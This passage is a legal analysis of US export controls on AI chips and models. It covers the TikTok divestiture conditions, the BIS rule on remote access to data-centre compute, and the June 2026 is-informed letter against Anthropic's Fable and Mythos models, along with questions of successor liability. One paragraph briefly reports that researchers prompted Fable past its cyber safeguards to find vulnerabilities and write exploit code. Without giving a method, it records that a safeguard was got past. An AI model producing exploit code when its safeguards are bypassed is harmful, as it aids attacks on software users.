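The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026) was still tracking the case in mid-November, with no reported ruling on the motion to dismiss. If the government wins on timing or standing, the court will not decide whether the licence is lawful.

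Lawmakers from both parties have questioned the deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told CBS News that the committee would hold a public hearing on whether the Chinese Communist Party could influence the algorithm and whether Americans' data was secure (*TikTok finalizes deal with China to avoid U.S. ban*). He added that most members did not know the deal's internal workings. The Democratic senator Ed Markey called for an investigation, complaining that the White House had provided "virtually no details", according to The Business Times (*US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*).

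### Terms that would carry over to an AI model

The 2024 law itself would reach few AI companies. Apart from ByteDance and TikTok, it covers only operators of apps where users can see other users' content, so it leaves out a chatbot that offers only private conversations. But a government or supplier could write the second condition into an AI rule or contract.

The ban on algorithm cooperation carries over most directly to AI models. It would bar the seller from retraining the model, supplying new versions or adjusting its behaviour after the sale. A ban on data sharing would bar the buyer from sending users' conversations back to the seller, which could use them to train its next model. Shared engineers and shared internal software would matter because they could let the seller keep changing the model and receive users' data.

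Other terms would need to change, because the TikTok law is meant to keep a Chinese company away from American users, while the chip rules are meant to keep American computing power away from Chinese companies. A divestiture condition for chips would have to cover the seller's use of the buyer's chips and any trained model that the buyer sends back. It could probably leave out advertising contracts.

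A complete separation may be easier for an AI model than it was for TikTok, which told the court that a new team would need years to learn its source code. A buyer that receives a full copy of a model's weights and the software to run them can keep using the model without further help. But once the model is out of date, a buyer that cannot train a successor will want one from the seller, and the two companies will resume their relationship through updates.

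### Company B under the second condition

Company B would fail the first condition, since A is headquartered in China and holds 40 percent of B, twice the threshold. Even if A reduced its stake to 19.9 percent, B might still fail, because the former chief engineer's 25 percent would also count if he is still domiciled in China.

B also does worse than the TikTok venture on the second condition.

| Tie to the seller | TikTok venture | Company B |
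|---|---|---|
| Seller's stake | 19.9 percent | 40 percent |
| Owner of the algorithm or model | ByteDance, reportedly | A |
| Who may change it | The venture | Only A |
| What the seller still does | Runs advertising, e-commerce and the link to the global app | Uses 600 of B's 1,000 chips |

The government's main defence of the TikTok licence is that the venture retrains and runs the algorithm itself. B could not make this argument, because it needs A for every change to the weights. The two companies are therefore cooperating on the model's operation, even if B pays a market price for the updates and decides freely when to install them. A's use of the 600 chips is a second operational tie, and the more serious one for an access restriction on compute.

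To meet both conditions, A would have to reduce its stake, stop using the chips, and give B the right to retrain the model without A's help. B would then resemble the TikTok venture, running a model under licence from a Chinese owner, and its legal position would depend on whether a licence alone counts as an operational relationship. A could avoid that question by selling B a copy of the weights outright, but China's 2026 ban on exporting AI models might prohibit the sale.

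## Purpose tests: for whom the computing is done

If A sold all its shares in B, it could still rent 600 of B's chips as an ordinary customer. A would then own none of B and direct none of its decisions, but it could train its models on the same American hardware as before. A purpose test covers such cases because it depends on who benefits from a transaction or a computation, whoever owns or runs the companies involved.

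The main example is the BIS rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026. It created a new control on data centres, section 744.24 of the EAR, which depends on how much compute companies from restricted countries get. In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS also interpreted an older control, section 744.23(a)(3) from 2023, as depending on the share of a data centre's compute that a company from a restricted country uses. BIS maintains that the older control has always had this meaning, which would make some past chip sales to South-East Asian data centres illegal.

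### How Chinese developers rent restricted chips

In a typical rental, an operator in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and installs them in its own building. A Chinese developer rents a certain number of the chips. Its engineers log in remotely, upload their data, run the training and download the weights. The developer never takes delivery of a chip and owns no part of the operator, so under the ownership, headquarters and control tests, the servers were sold to a Malaysian company. As National Law Review points out, operators had little reason to send chips on to China illegally when selling time on them appeared to be lawful.

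How much of China's AI computing takes place abroad is unknown. BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). A reliable estimate would need the operators' customer records.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

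### The new control on data centres

Section 744.24 requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including American allies. As National Law Review points out, the text does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not left the United States.

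TPP measures a chip's speed. It is twice the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the operation in bits. An H100 performs 494.75 trillion of these operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. Exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of its 72-chip B200 racks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice the threshold, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence.

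Because the threshold adds up the speed of chips, it doesn't count how long a company uses them. A company that uses 700 H100s for a year stays below it, while one that uses 800 for a weekend exceeds it, although the first gets about 160 times as much computing.

The rule also leaves unclear which customers' use an operator must add together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 80 H100s in the same building. Together they have about 12.7 million TPP, but none has more than 1.3 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether the operator must combine them. BIS's explanation supports either reading, since it refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies".

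#### Linked data centres

The operator must count linked data centres as one. Data centres are linked if a network connects them, physically or digitally, so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Without this rule, an operator could put 600 chips in each of two neighbouring buildings, run them as a single cluster and count each building separately.

The definition allows a company to stay lawfully below the threshold by dividing its compute among data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres and have about 111 million TPP in total, more than nine times the threshold, without exceeding it at any site. It could not easily train one very large model that way, because the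 chips would have to exchange data constantly. But it could run a finished model at all ten sites, with each answering a share of its users' queries.

#### Customers who work for someone else

The phrase "to or for" extends the control beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to the preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, the control covers a data centre whose customer is not a restricted-country company but trains models for one, helps train them, or provides models to one. A clear example of such a customer is a Singapore contractor that rents 800 H100s to train a model ordered by a Beijing company.

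The third category, providing models, could reach much further. Some Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy AI services from OpenAI and Google, and these subsidiaries count as restricted-country companies. If OpenAI served one of them from a large data centre in Europe, the data centre's operator would be giving compute to a customer that provides models to a restricted-country company. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centres that American companies operate.

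The result depends on which compute the operator counts. If it counts only the compute that serves the Chinese-owned customer, it may never come near the threshold. If it counts everything OpenAI rents there, a single subscription in Singapore could create a licence requirement for the whole site. The preamble specifies which customers matter but not how much of their compute to include. The narrower count better fits the rule's aim, since BIS wanted to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can reach.

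#### Changes of use

The control continues to apply after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Osaka serves Japanese customers for two years, loses some of them, and rents 800 of its H100s to a company from Shenzhen. The chips stay in the same racks with the same operator, but BIS treats the change as a transfer (in-country) under the EAR's definition, so the operator needs a licence. The duty falls on whoever possesses the chips or makes the transfer, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

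An operator therefore has to measure its restricted customers' use continuously. A supplier has to warn each buyer when it sells the chips that a later change may need a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not tell it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

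#### The exception for recommender systems

The control exempts compute that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products, services or content, such as the next video in a social media feed. BIS exempts them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security.

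The rule depends on what the computation is used for as well as who the customer is. ByteDance could rent 2,000 H100s abroad to rank videos, and the control would not apply. If it also trained a language model on those chips, it would lose the exception, because the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that this holds even if the generating system also makes recommendations. The two jobs look much alike from outside because both keep the same chips busy, so the exception depends heavily on honest reporting.

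#### Licences and existing customers

BIS will consider licence applications case by case. It is stricter with direct sales, and presumes it will refuse licences for most advanced chips sold to companies from restricted countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to rent chips that it could not buy. That makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a rental customer.

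Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted-country companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that an operator must have the licence by then, so a pending application is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

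An operator that keeps serving the same Chinese customer on the same chips neither ships nor changes anything, so it is hard to see which transaction would need the licence BIS threatens to require. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat probably works through supply, since an operator that ignored the deadline might be able to keep running its current chips but not buy more.

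### BIS's reading of the 2023 control

Section 744.23(a)(3), the headquarters control of 2023, covers advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. Most companies read those words as covering chips that a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary would receive.

In the November preamble, BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases in which the restricted-country company is the recipient or end user of the chips. According to BIS, the words "for an entity" also cover exports on that company's behalf. For example, the company may buy the chips, directly or indirectly, even if somebody else takes delivery. It may also be the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of the total compute.

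Unlike the new control, the second example depends on the user's share of a data centre, so it has no minimum size. A Chinese university spin-off that uses 20 of the 30 H100s in a small Bangkok data centre is the primary user, though it has only about 0.3 million TPP, a fortieth of the new threshold. Minority users are outside the older control however much computing power they have. A company with 40 percent of a 100,000-chip data centre is therefore exempt from it, though the company has more than 600 million TPP and the new control plainly covers it.

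BIS advised companies that, on this reading, have broken the 2023 control to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. That makes the 90-day provision awkward for some operators. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H100s and a Chinese developer uses 1,400 of them, about 22 million TPP. To continue, the operator must apply for a licence under the new control. But BIS would learn from the application that a restricted-country company is the data centre's primary user, and could conclude that the seller of the chips had needed a licence all along.

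### Company B and the 600 chips

Company B is probably not a restricted-country company itself, so the count starts with the chips A uses. A uses 600 chips with a total of 9.5 million TPP, which is 2.5 million below the new control's threshold. It would have to use another 158 chips to exceed the threshold.

Under the 2023 control, as BIS reads it, A is the primary remote user if the Malaysian data centre's only chips are the 1,000 that B rents, because A then uses 60 percent of the centre's compute. In that case, the seller of the chips would have needed a licence if it knew of the plan.

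Suppose that A takes another 200 H100s at a linked site that has only those 200. A then has 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, and uses two thirds of the two sites' combined 1,200 chips, so both controls apply. If the sites were not linked, A would stay below the new threshold at each one, although it would still be the primary user of both. The table shows these cases and two others, assuming that the operator counts only A's own use.

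| What A uses | A's compute | A's share of all chips | New control (more than 12 million TPP) | 2023 control as BIS reads it (more than 50 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 chips | 9.5 million TPP | 60% | No licence | Licence |
| 800 of 1,200 chips at two linked sites | 12.7 million TPP | 67% | Licence | Licence |
| 600 of 10,000 chips | 9.5 million TPP | 6% | No licence | No licence |
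| 800 of 10,000 chips | 12.7 million TPP | 8% | Licence | No licence |

The third row shows how much the result depends on the size of the building. If B's 1,000 chips stand in a hall with 9,000 others that A never touches, A is a minor customer of the data centre, even though its dealings with B have not changed. BIS refers to "the data center computing capacity", which supports counting every chip in the building. But a licence requirement concerns a particular shipment, and if the operator ordered 1,000 chips to fill B's contract, it is natural to ask whom those chips were for, in which case A would still be the main user.

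B's own status could also change the count for the new control. If the former chief engineer is A's nominee, B is itself a restricted-country company, and all 1,000 chips would count, for a total of about 15.8 million TPP. The total could be the same without any hidden shareholding if B helps train A's models, for example by preparing data on its 400 chips. B would then be a customer of the kind the preamble describes, and an operator that counts everything such a customer rents would again reach 15.8 million.

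Suppose instead that B uses its 400 chips only to answer questions from Indonesian customers. A earns money if the licence provides for fees, but it gets no computing or model. None of the preamble's three categories describes that arrangement, so the 400 chips probably would not count. The rule's purpose test depends on who gets the computing power and its products, and generally not on who profits.

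If A and B reached their arrangement before 19 November 2026, the 90-day provision would probably not apply to them, since A's 9.5 million TPP is likely too low to count as a "significant volume". A's later expansion to 800 chips would be a change of use, and the operator would need a licence before allowing it. New chips for the Malaysian site would need a licence anyway because of the destination.

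### Whether the 2023 control always covered rentals

The words "for an entity" can support BIS's reading in the clearest cases. If a Chinese company pays for 1,000 chips and a Malaysian company takes delivery, the chips are for the Chinese company in any ordinary sense. The same is true if an operator orders chips to fill a contract that gives one Chinese customer the whole cluster. The purpose of the control in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also supports this reading, because a long lease lets a Chinese company train models abroad just as a purchase does.

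The wording fits less well when an operator buys chips for general rental and a Chinese customer later uses 55 percent of them, because nobody would have said at the time of shipment that the chips were for that customer. The 50 percent figure does not appear in the phrase that BIS was interpreting. The example in BIS's text of the control is a "PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located abroad, which is a Chinese company that receives chips and rents them to others. An example does not limit a rule, but a drafter thinking of rentals by Chinese customers could easily have mentioned them.

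BIS's earlier advice is harder to reconcile with the claim that the control "has never been" narrower. In January 2009, the agency first issued its opinion that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS can answer that those opinions concerned the service, while the 2023 control concerns the hardware. An operator might then have been free to sell computing time to a Chinese company even though its supplier could not ship chips for that purpose. This distinction is logically sound, but it would have made the operator's freedom nearly useless, and BIS did not spell it out in the 2023 text.

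A May 2025 policy statement is stronger evidence against BIS, because it addressed this situation after the 2023 control was in force. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that supplying advanced chips to cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the training might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If BIS had thought that such shipments already needed a licence whenever the Chinese company was the main user, the obvious course would have been to cite that requirement. Instead it directed suppliers to look for a military use, which would have been unnecessary if a licence was already required.

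The May 2026 guidance is less useful to either side. BIS (2026) let data centre operators carry on only if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, which leaves open whether renting to a Chinese company complied.

Industry behaved as if rentals were lawful. Chinese companies leased capacity on a large scale, and law firms have treated the November rule as closing a gap. Greenberg Traurig writes of a "remote access gap" under the earlier controls, A&O Shearman states that Chinese companies had been able to rent the chips in South-East Asia, and Legal 500 writes that US export controls did not previously bar such access. The firms' agreement does not settle the law, because they advise the sellers and operators who would benefit from a narrow reading, but it does show that experienced export lawyers had not understood the control as BIS now describes it. Morrison Foerster calls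 BIS's assertions about past data centre deals "significant but contestable".

Congress had also been considering the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would have extended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS regulates exports, to let the agency restrict remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale reports that the outgoing Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, and that BIS had pressed for it, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. The bill had some bipartisan support but has not become law.

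BIS's support for the bill is consistent with its reading of the 2023 control, because the bill would have let BIS regulate access to chips, including chips that an operator had lawfully installed years before, while the 2023 control requires a licence to ship chips. Congress had already given BIS power over shipments. The bill's history is a more serious problem for the part of section 744.24 that requires an operator to get a licence because it has accepted a new customer. BIS relies there on the definition of a transfer, but if changing customers was already a transfer, BIS had less need for new powers over remote access.

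BIS also calls the new section a "logical extension of existing controls". This is consistent with its claim about the past if the 2023 control covered primary users and the new one adds large minority users. But BIS introduced the new section by explaining that a licence was then required for chips "for entities" from restricted countries, and that the rule would now limit those entities' remote access. A reader would conclude that remote access was the new element, which is how the industry had understood it.

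The 2023 control probably covered chips that a supplier knew a Chinese company had paid for or would use exclusively, and the 50 percent test is probably new. On this reading, the 2023 control would still catch some past deals, particularly data centres that operators built for a single Chinese tenant. Suppliers now have BIS's view in writing and can plan for it. For shipments between 2023 and November 2026, they can argue that they had no fair notice of the wider meaning, and the May 2025 statement would be their best evidence.

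## Orders that name one company: whether they bind the company that takes over

The November 2026 rule applies to any supplier whose customers pass a threshold, but some restrictions name a single company. The most prominent one in AI is the is-informed letter on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 and withdrew after 18 days. Anthropic never tried to move the models to another company. If it had, the department would have needed some legal means of restricting the new company.

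### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls of this kind depend on what the exporter knows. Section 744.22 of the EAR requires a licence for any item if the exporter knows that it is for the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. The section also lets BIS "inform" an exporter that specific transactions need a licence because the risk of such use is unacceptable. The exporter then needs a licence for those transactions regardless of what it knows about the customer. BIS can give this notice to one company or publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in which case it applies to everyone. Officials must presume that they will refuse the licence.

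In August 2022, BIS used such letters to tell Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their most advanced AI processors to China. The requirement applied only to those two companies until BIS issued general chip rules that October.

A letter takes effect at once and needs no public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter also does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

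### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

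The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described it as grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Kessler testified that the government had made its own assessment, but it has not published one that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

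Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a copy that Bloomberg News saw. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

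Lutnick cited the power in section 744.22 to inform a company of a risk of military-intelligence use. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that provision before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

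Both grounds drew objections. The first ground concerns only certain countries, but the order was worldwide. On the second, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but this does not fully answer the members, because their question concerned a process in a different provision.

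On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos, but not Fable, for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mondaq reports that Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

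Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to all users the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

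### Whether access to a model is an export

Users of Fable send requests and receive answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. So, at least for foreign users in the United States, the order was lawful only if answering a request releases the model's technology.

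*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, makes the most detailed case against the government. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. BIS's older advice that selling computing capacity is not an export also supports that case.

The essay addresses the government's likely argument that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. It compares access to a model with the release of ordinary software. The EAR treat the release of source code, which people can read, as a deemed export, but not the release of object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet this does not make releasing object code a controlled release. The comparison is good, although distillation may be much easier to do on a large scale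 than such reconstruction.

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology, which the EAR define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify. Controlling all access is the hardest to justify. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, so a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

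No court has ruled on whether an order that names one company binds the company that takes over. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, but dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

The uncertainty matters less when a developer hands its model to another company, because the developer then usually delivers the weights. The government therefore has a stronger claim to control the handover than to control ordinary use.

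### What could reach the new company

If an American developer receives a letter like Anthropic's and then moves the model to a new company, the letter on its face binds only the developer. Lutnick addressed Anthropic's letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the operative sentence begins "Until further notice, you must submit an application".

If the new company is in Singapore, the developer needs a licence to send it the weights, because the letter covers every foreign destination. If the developer sends them without one, the Singapore company risks liability too, because the EAR forbid anyone to cause or aid a violation, or to use an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. According to a Justice Department court filing, it is also a crime to conspire in, or cause, a wilful violation of an export order.

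The letter is much easier to avoid inside the United States. The EAR's definition of a foreign person does not include a company incorporated in the United States, so a developer in California can deliver the weights to a new Delaware company without exporting anything. If the Delaware company then opens the model to users in France, it breaks no licence requirement unless another rule applies, because it has received no letter. Without a violation, no one can be liable for helping to commit one. The government would have to either argue that the developer is still the exporter, for example because its engineers run the servers, or rely on the general ban on acts intended to evade the EAR.

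#### A second letter or a public rule

The simplest answer is for BIS to send a second letter to the new company. It could do so within days, since it needs neither public comment nor other departments' approval. But officials would first have to learn of the transfer, and foreign users could reach the model in the meantime.

BIS could also issue a notice in the Federal Register under section 744.22 that names no company and binds whoever holds the model. Alternatively, BIS could put models above a published technical threshold into a temporary category of the export control list, as Mondaq suggests. That control would apply to the item, so a change of owner would not affect it.

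Exemptions and promises have the same weakness as the letter. The 26 June exemption covered the organisations on Lutnick's list, so a company that bought the business of one of them would have had to ask to be added. Anthropic made the commitments that persuaded Lutnick to lift the order, and a buyer of Fable would not have made them.

#### Denial orders and related persons

Under section 766.23 of the EAR, BIS can extend certain orders to persons "then or thereafter related" to the original target. The words "or thereafter" mean that the rule can cover a company formed after the order. The relationship can be ownership, control, a position of responsibility, affiliation or another business connection. The official who issues the order must find that the extension is needed to prevent evasion.

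The rule sets no ownership percentage, and a "connection in the conduct of trade or business" could include an ordinary supply contract. In practice, the finding about evasion limits which companies an order can reach. Except in emergency proceedings, BIS must give the related company notice and a chance to object. According to eCFR's *Related persons*, the company can appeal only on whether it is related to the target and whether the order is justified to prevent evasion, so it cannot argue that BIS was wrong to act against the target.

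Section 766.23 does not, however, cover is-informed letters. It applies to orders under part 766 of the regulations, which deals with enforcement proceedings, whereas BIS issues the letters under part 744. The main orders under part 766 are denial orders, which bar a person from dealing in items subject to the EAR, usually as a penalty. Under a December 2023 denial order against a defendant named Chen, BIS may extend the order to anyone related to him (Justia, 2023).

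BIS would therefore need grounds for a denial order before it could use the rule against a successor. A temporary denial order requires only an imminent violation. According to the eCFR, it lasts up to 180 days, BIS can ask to renew it, and it can cover related persons from the start. If a developer kept serving foreign users through a new company, BIS could seek a temporary order against both. But a denial order covers every item subject to the EAR, including servers and software, while Lutnick's letter covered two models. Using a denial order to enforce a letter would be a severe step against an American AI company, which would have strong reason to challenge it.

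### How far an injunction extends

Courts face the same problem when a defendant moves its business to another company after an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. These court decisions do not govern letters from BIS, but they would apply directly if the restriction were an injunction, such as one an AI company won against a customer for copying its model.

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), an injunction binds only three groups, and only those members who have actual notice of it: the parties; their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and others "in active concert or participation" with any of these people. An independent company that does the forbidden thing for its own reasons is in none of these groups. In *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff* (1930), the federal appeals court in New York held that a man who had worked for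 his brother, the defendant, and then set up his own business was free to do what the injunction forbade his brother to do. He would have been in contempt if he had been helping his brother.

In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. NLRB* (1945), a company objected that a labour board order also named its "successors and assigns". The Supreme Court let the words stand but held that they did not extend the order beyond the groups listed in Rule 65. A successor is in contempt if it is one of the "instrumentalities through which defendant seeks to evade an order", or if it joins the defendant in breaking the order. Whether a successor meets either condition depends on its relations with the defendant and its behaviour. BIS could therefore gain little by adding "successors and assigns" to a letter, if courts read the letter the same way.

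*Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973) went further. The labour board had ordered Golden State to reinstate a driver it had unlawfully dismissed and to pay his lost wages. All American Beverages, knowing of the order, bought the bottling business and ran it without substantial change. It was a genuine buyer and was not accused of helping Golden State escape the order. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the board could require it to reinstate the driver and share liability for his lost wages. The Court reasoned that a buyer who knows of such an order can ask for a lower price or a promise of reimbursement.

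This case is the strongest authority for binding an independent buyer, but it doesn't fit a licence requirement very well. All American had to repair a wrong already done to one man, and only after a hearing on whether it was a successor. A licence requirement controls future sales and reflects a judgement about one company's product and safeguards. The buyer might have better safeguards, or no foreign customers.

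A buyer may also be unaware of a letter unless the seller mentions it, because BIS sends letters confidentially. Journalists obtained Lutnick's letter within days because Anthropic had switched off two well-known models. If a small developer received a similar letter, its buyer might learn of it only by asking.

### Liability for past violations

A buyer may also have to pay for export violations that the seller committed before the sale. In the leading case, Sigma-Aldrich, an American chemical company, bought a biochemicals business in 1997. BIS charged that the business had exported toxins without licences before and after the purchase.

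Sigma-Aldrich had bought the assets rather than the company. According to ACC Docket's *A Lean Approach to Evaluating and Addressing Export Compliance Issues*, the traditional rule is that a buyer of assets does not take on the seller's liabilities, with four exceptions. The buyer is liable if it agreed to be, if the deal was really a merger, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or if the parties arranged the sale to escape liability.

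In 2002 the administrative law judge, Peter Fitzpatrick, applied a wider test called substantial continuity. According to CCBJ's *Mergers, Acquisitions And Due Diligence In International Trade*, he considered whether the buyer kept the same employees, supervisors and production facilities and kept making the same products. He also considered whether it kept the old company's name, assets and general business and presented itself to the public as a continuation of it. He relied as well on an 1873 statute under which "company" in federal law includes a corporation's successors and assigns.

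Sigma-Aldrich then settled for $1.76 million, so no court reviewed the ruling. BIS announced that it would hold companies responsible for violations by businesses they acquire. Sigma-Aldrich's lawyer, Stanley Marcuss, disputed that the ruling established this, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. His objection has some support, because in 2003 the federal appeals court in New York stopped using the test in pollution cases, partly because *Bestfoods* had pointed courts back to ordinary company law.

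BIS has nevertheless kept using it. In 2014 it fined C.A. Litzler $45,000 for another company's export of a machine in 2005, six years before Litzler bought that company's assets (Export Law Blog, 2014). The exporter had ceased operations, so Litzler was the obvious company to fine.

The rule makes the buyer liable for the seller's violations but does not transfer a licence requirement. If a developer violated an is-informed letter and then sold its business, the buyer might owe the penalty for those exports and still be free to export without a licence until BIS wrote to it.

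### Weights, staff and customers

The continuity factors come from cases about factories, but the seller of a model can keep a copy of its weights. If the seller goes on running the model, the buyer has the main asset but hasn't replaced the seller. The letter still binds the seller, which can still pay any fine. The case for treating the buyer as a successor is much stronger if the seller deletes its copy, closes its service and moves its customers to the buyer.

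A buyer that hires the engineers who trained the model can change it and continue the business without the seller. The engineers also know about the order, so the buyer would find it hard to deny having had notice of it. Customers are probably the most important factor for an order like Lutnick's, because it restricted who could use the models. If the foreign customers move to the new company with their accounts and prices unchanged, the business that the government tried to stop has resumed.

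Suppose all three move. The table compares two cases. In the first, a stranger pays the market price and has no further dealings with the seller. In the second, the seller's former executives run a new company in which the seller keeps a stake.

| Means of reaching the new company | Sale to a stranger | Sale to an insider |
|---|---|---|
| The original letter | Does not bind the buyer | Does not bind the buyer, but covers anything the seller still exports |
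| A second letter | Available if the risk remains | Available if the risk remains |
| A denial order extended under section 766.23 | Hard to justify without continuing ties | Available once BIS has a denial order against the seller |
| An injunction against the seller | Possible under *Golden State* if the buyer knew, mainly to repair a past wrong | Binding if the buyer knows of it and acts together with the seller |
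| A fine for the seller's past exports | Possible under *Sigma-Aldrich* | Possible under *Sigma-Aldrich* |

An unrelated buyer can be liable for the seller's past violations just because it continues the seller's business, even if the buyer is innocent. Morgan Lewis stresses that the seller in *Sigma-Aldrich* was unrelated to the buyer. The rules on future conduct mostly depend on ties between the two companies, so they pose a much greater risk to a related buyer. This division seems fair when the seller has really left. But an unrelated buyer with the same weights, engineers and foreign customers may present the same danger that prompted the letter, and only a second letter or a general rule would address it.

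### Company B and orders against A

A letter like Anthropic's would be an odd choice against Company A, which developed its model in China. The EAR cover foreign technology only in limited cases, so BIS would first have to show that the model was subject to its rules.

A denial order against A is easier to imagine, for instance after an unlicensed purchase of chips. BIS would then have an obvious case for extending the order to B under section 766.23, because A owns 40 percent of B, supplies its only model and uses most of its chips. The former chief engineer's past at A may be another connection. BIS would not need to show that the engineer is A's nominee, and the investment fund's 35 percent stake would be no defence. B's best argument on appeal would be that it has a real business of its own and does not help A obtain American technology, but that argument would be hard to maintain while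 A uses 600 American chips through B.

Holding B to an injunction would take more proof. Suppose a US court ordered A to stop training its model on answers from Claude, and A kept doing so. If B knew of the order and deployed the resulting updates, it would probably be acting in concert with A. If the engineer had instead left A for good and built his own model at B without A's help, *Alemite* suggests the injunction would not bind him.

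The *Sigma-Aldrich* test poses less risk to B. A still exists and has only licensed the model to B, so B continues at most part of A's business, and BIS could pursue A itself for any past violations.

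## Who answers for a model after it is transferred, renamed or modified

Access restrictions forbid certain actions, such as selling chips to a listed company. Laws on deployment also impose duties, such as documenting a model, assessing its risks and reporting serious incidents. When a developer hands its model to another company, these laws have to assign the duties to one company or divide them between the two. If they leave a duty unassigned, a reorganisation can end it without anyone breaking a rule.

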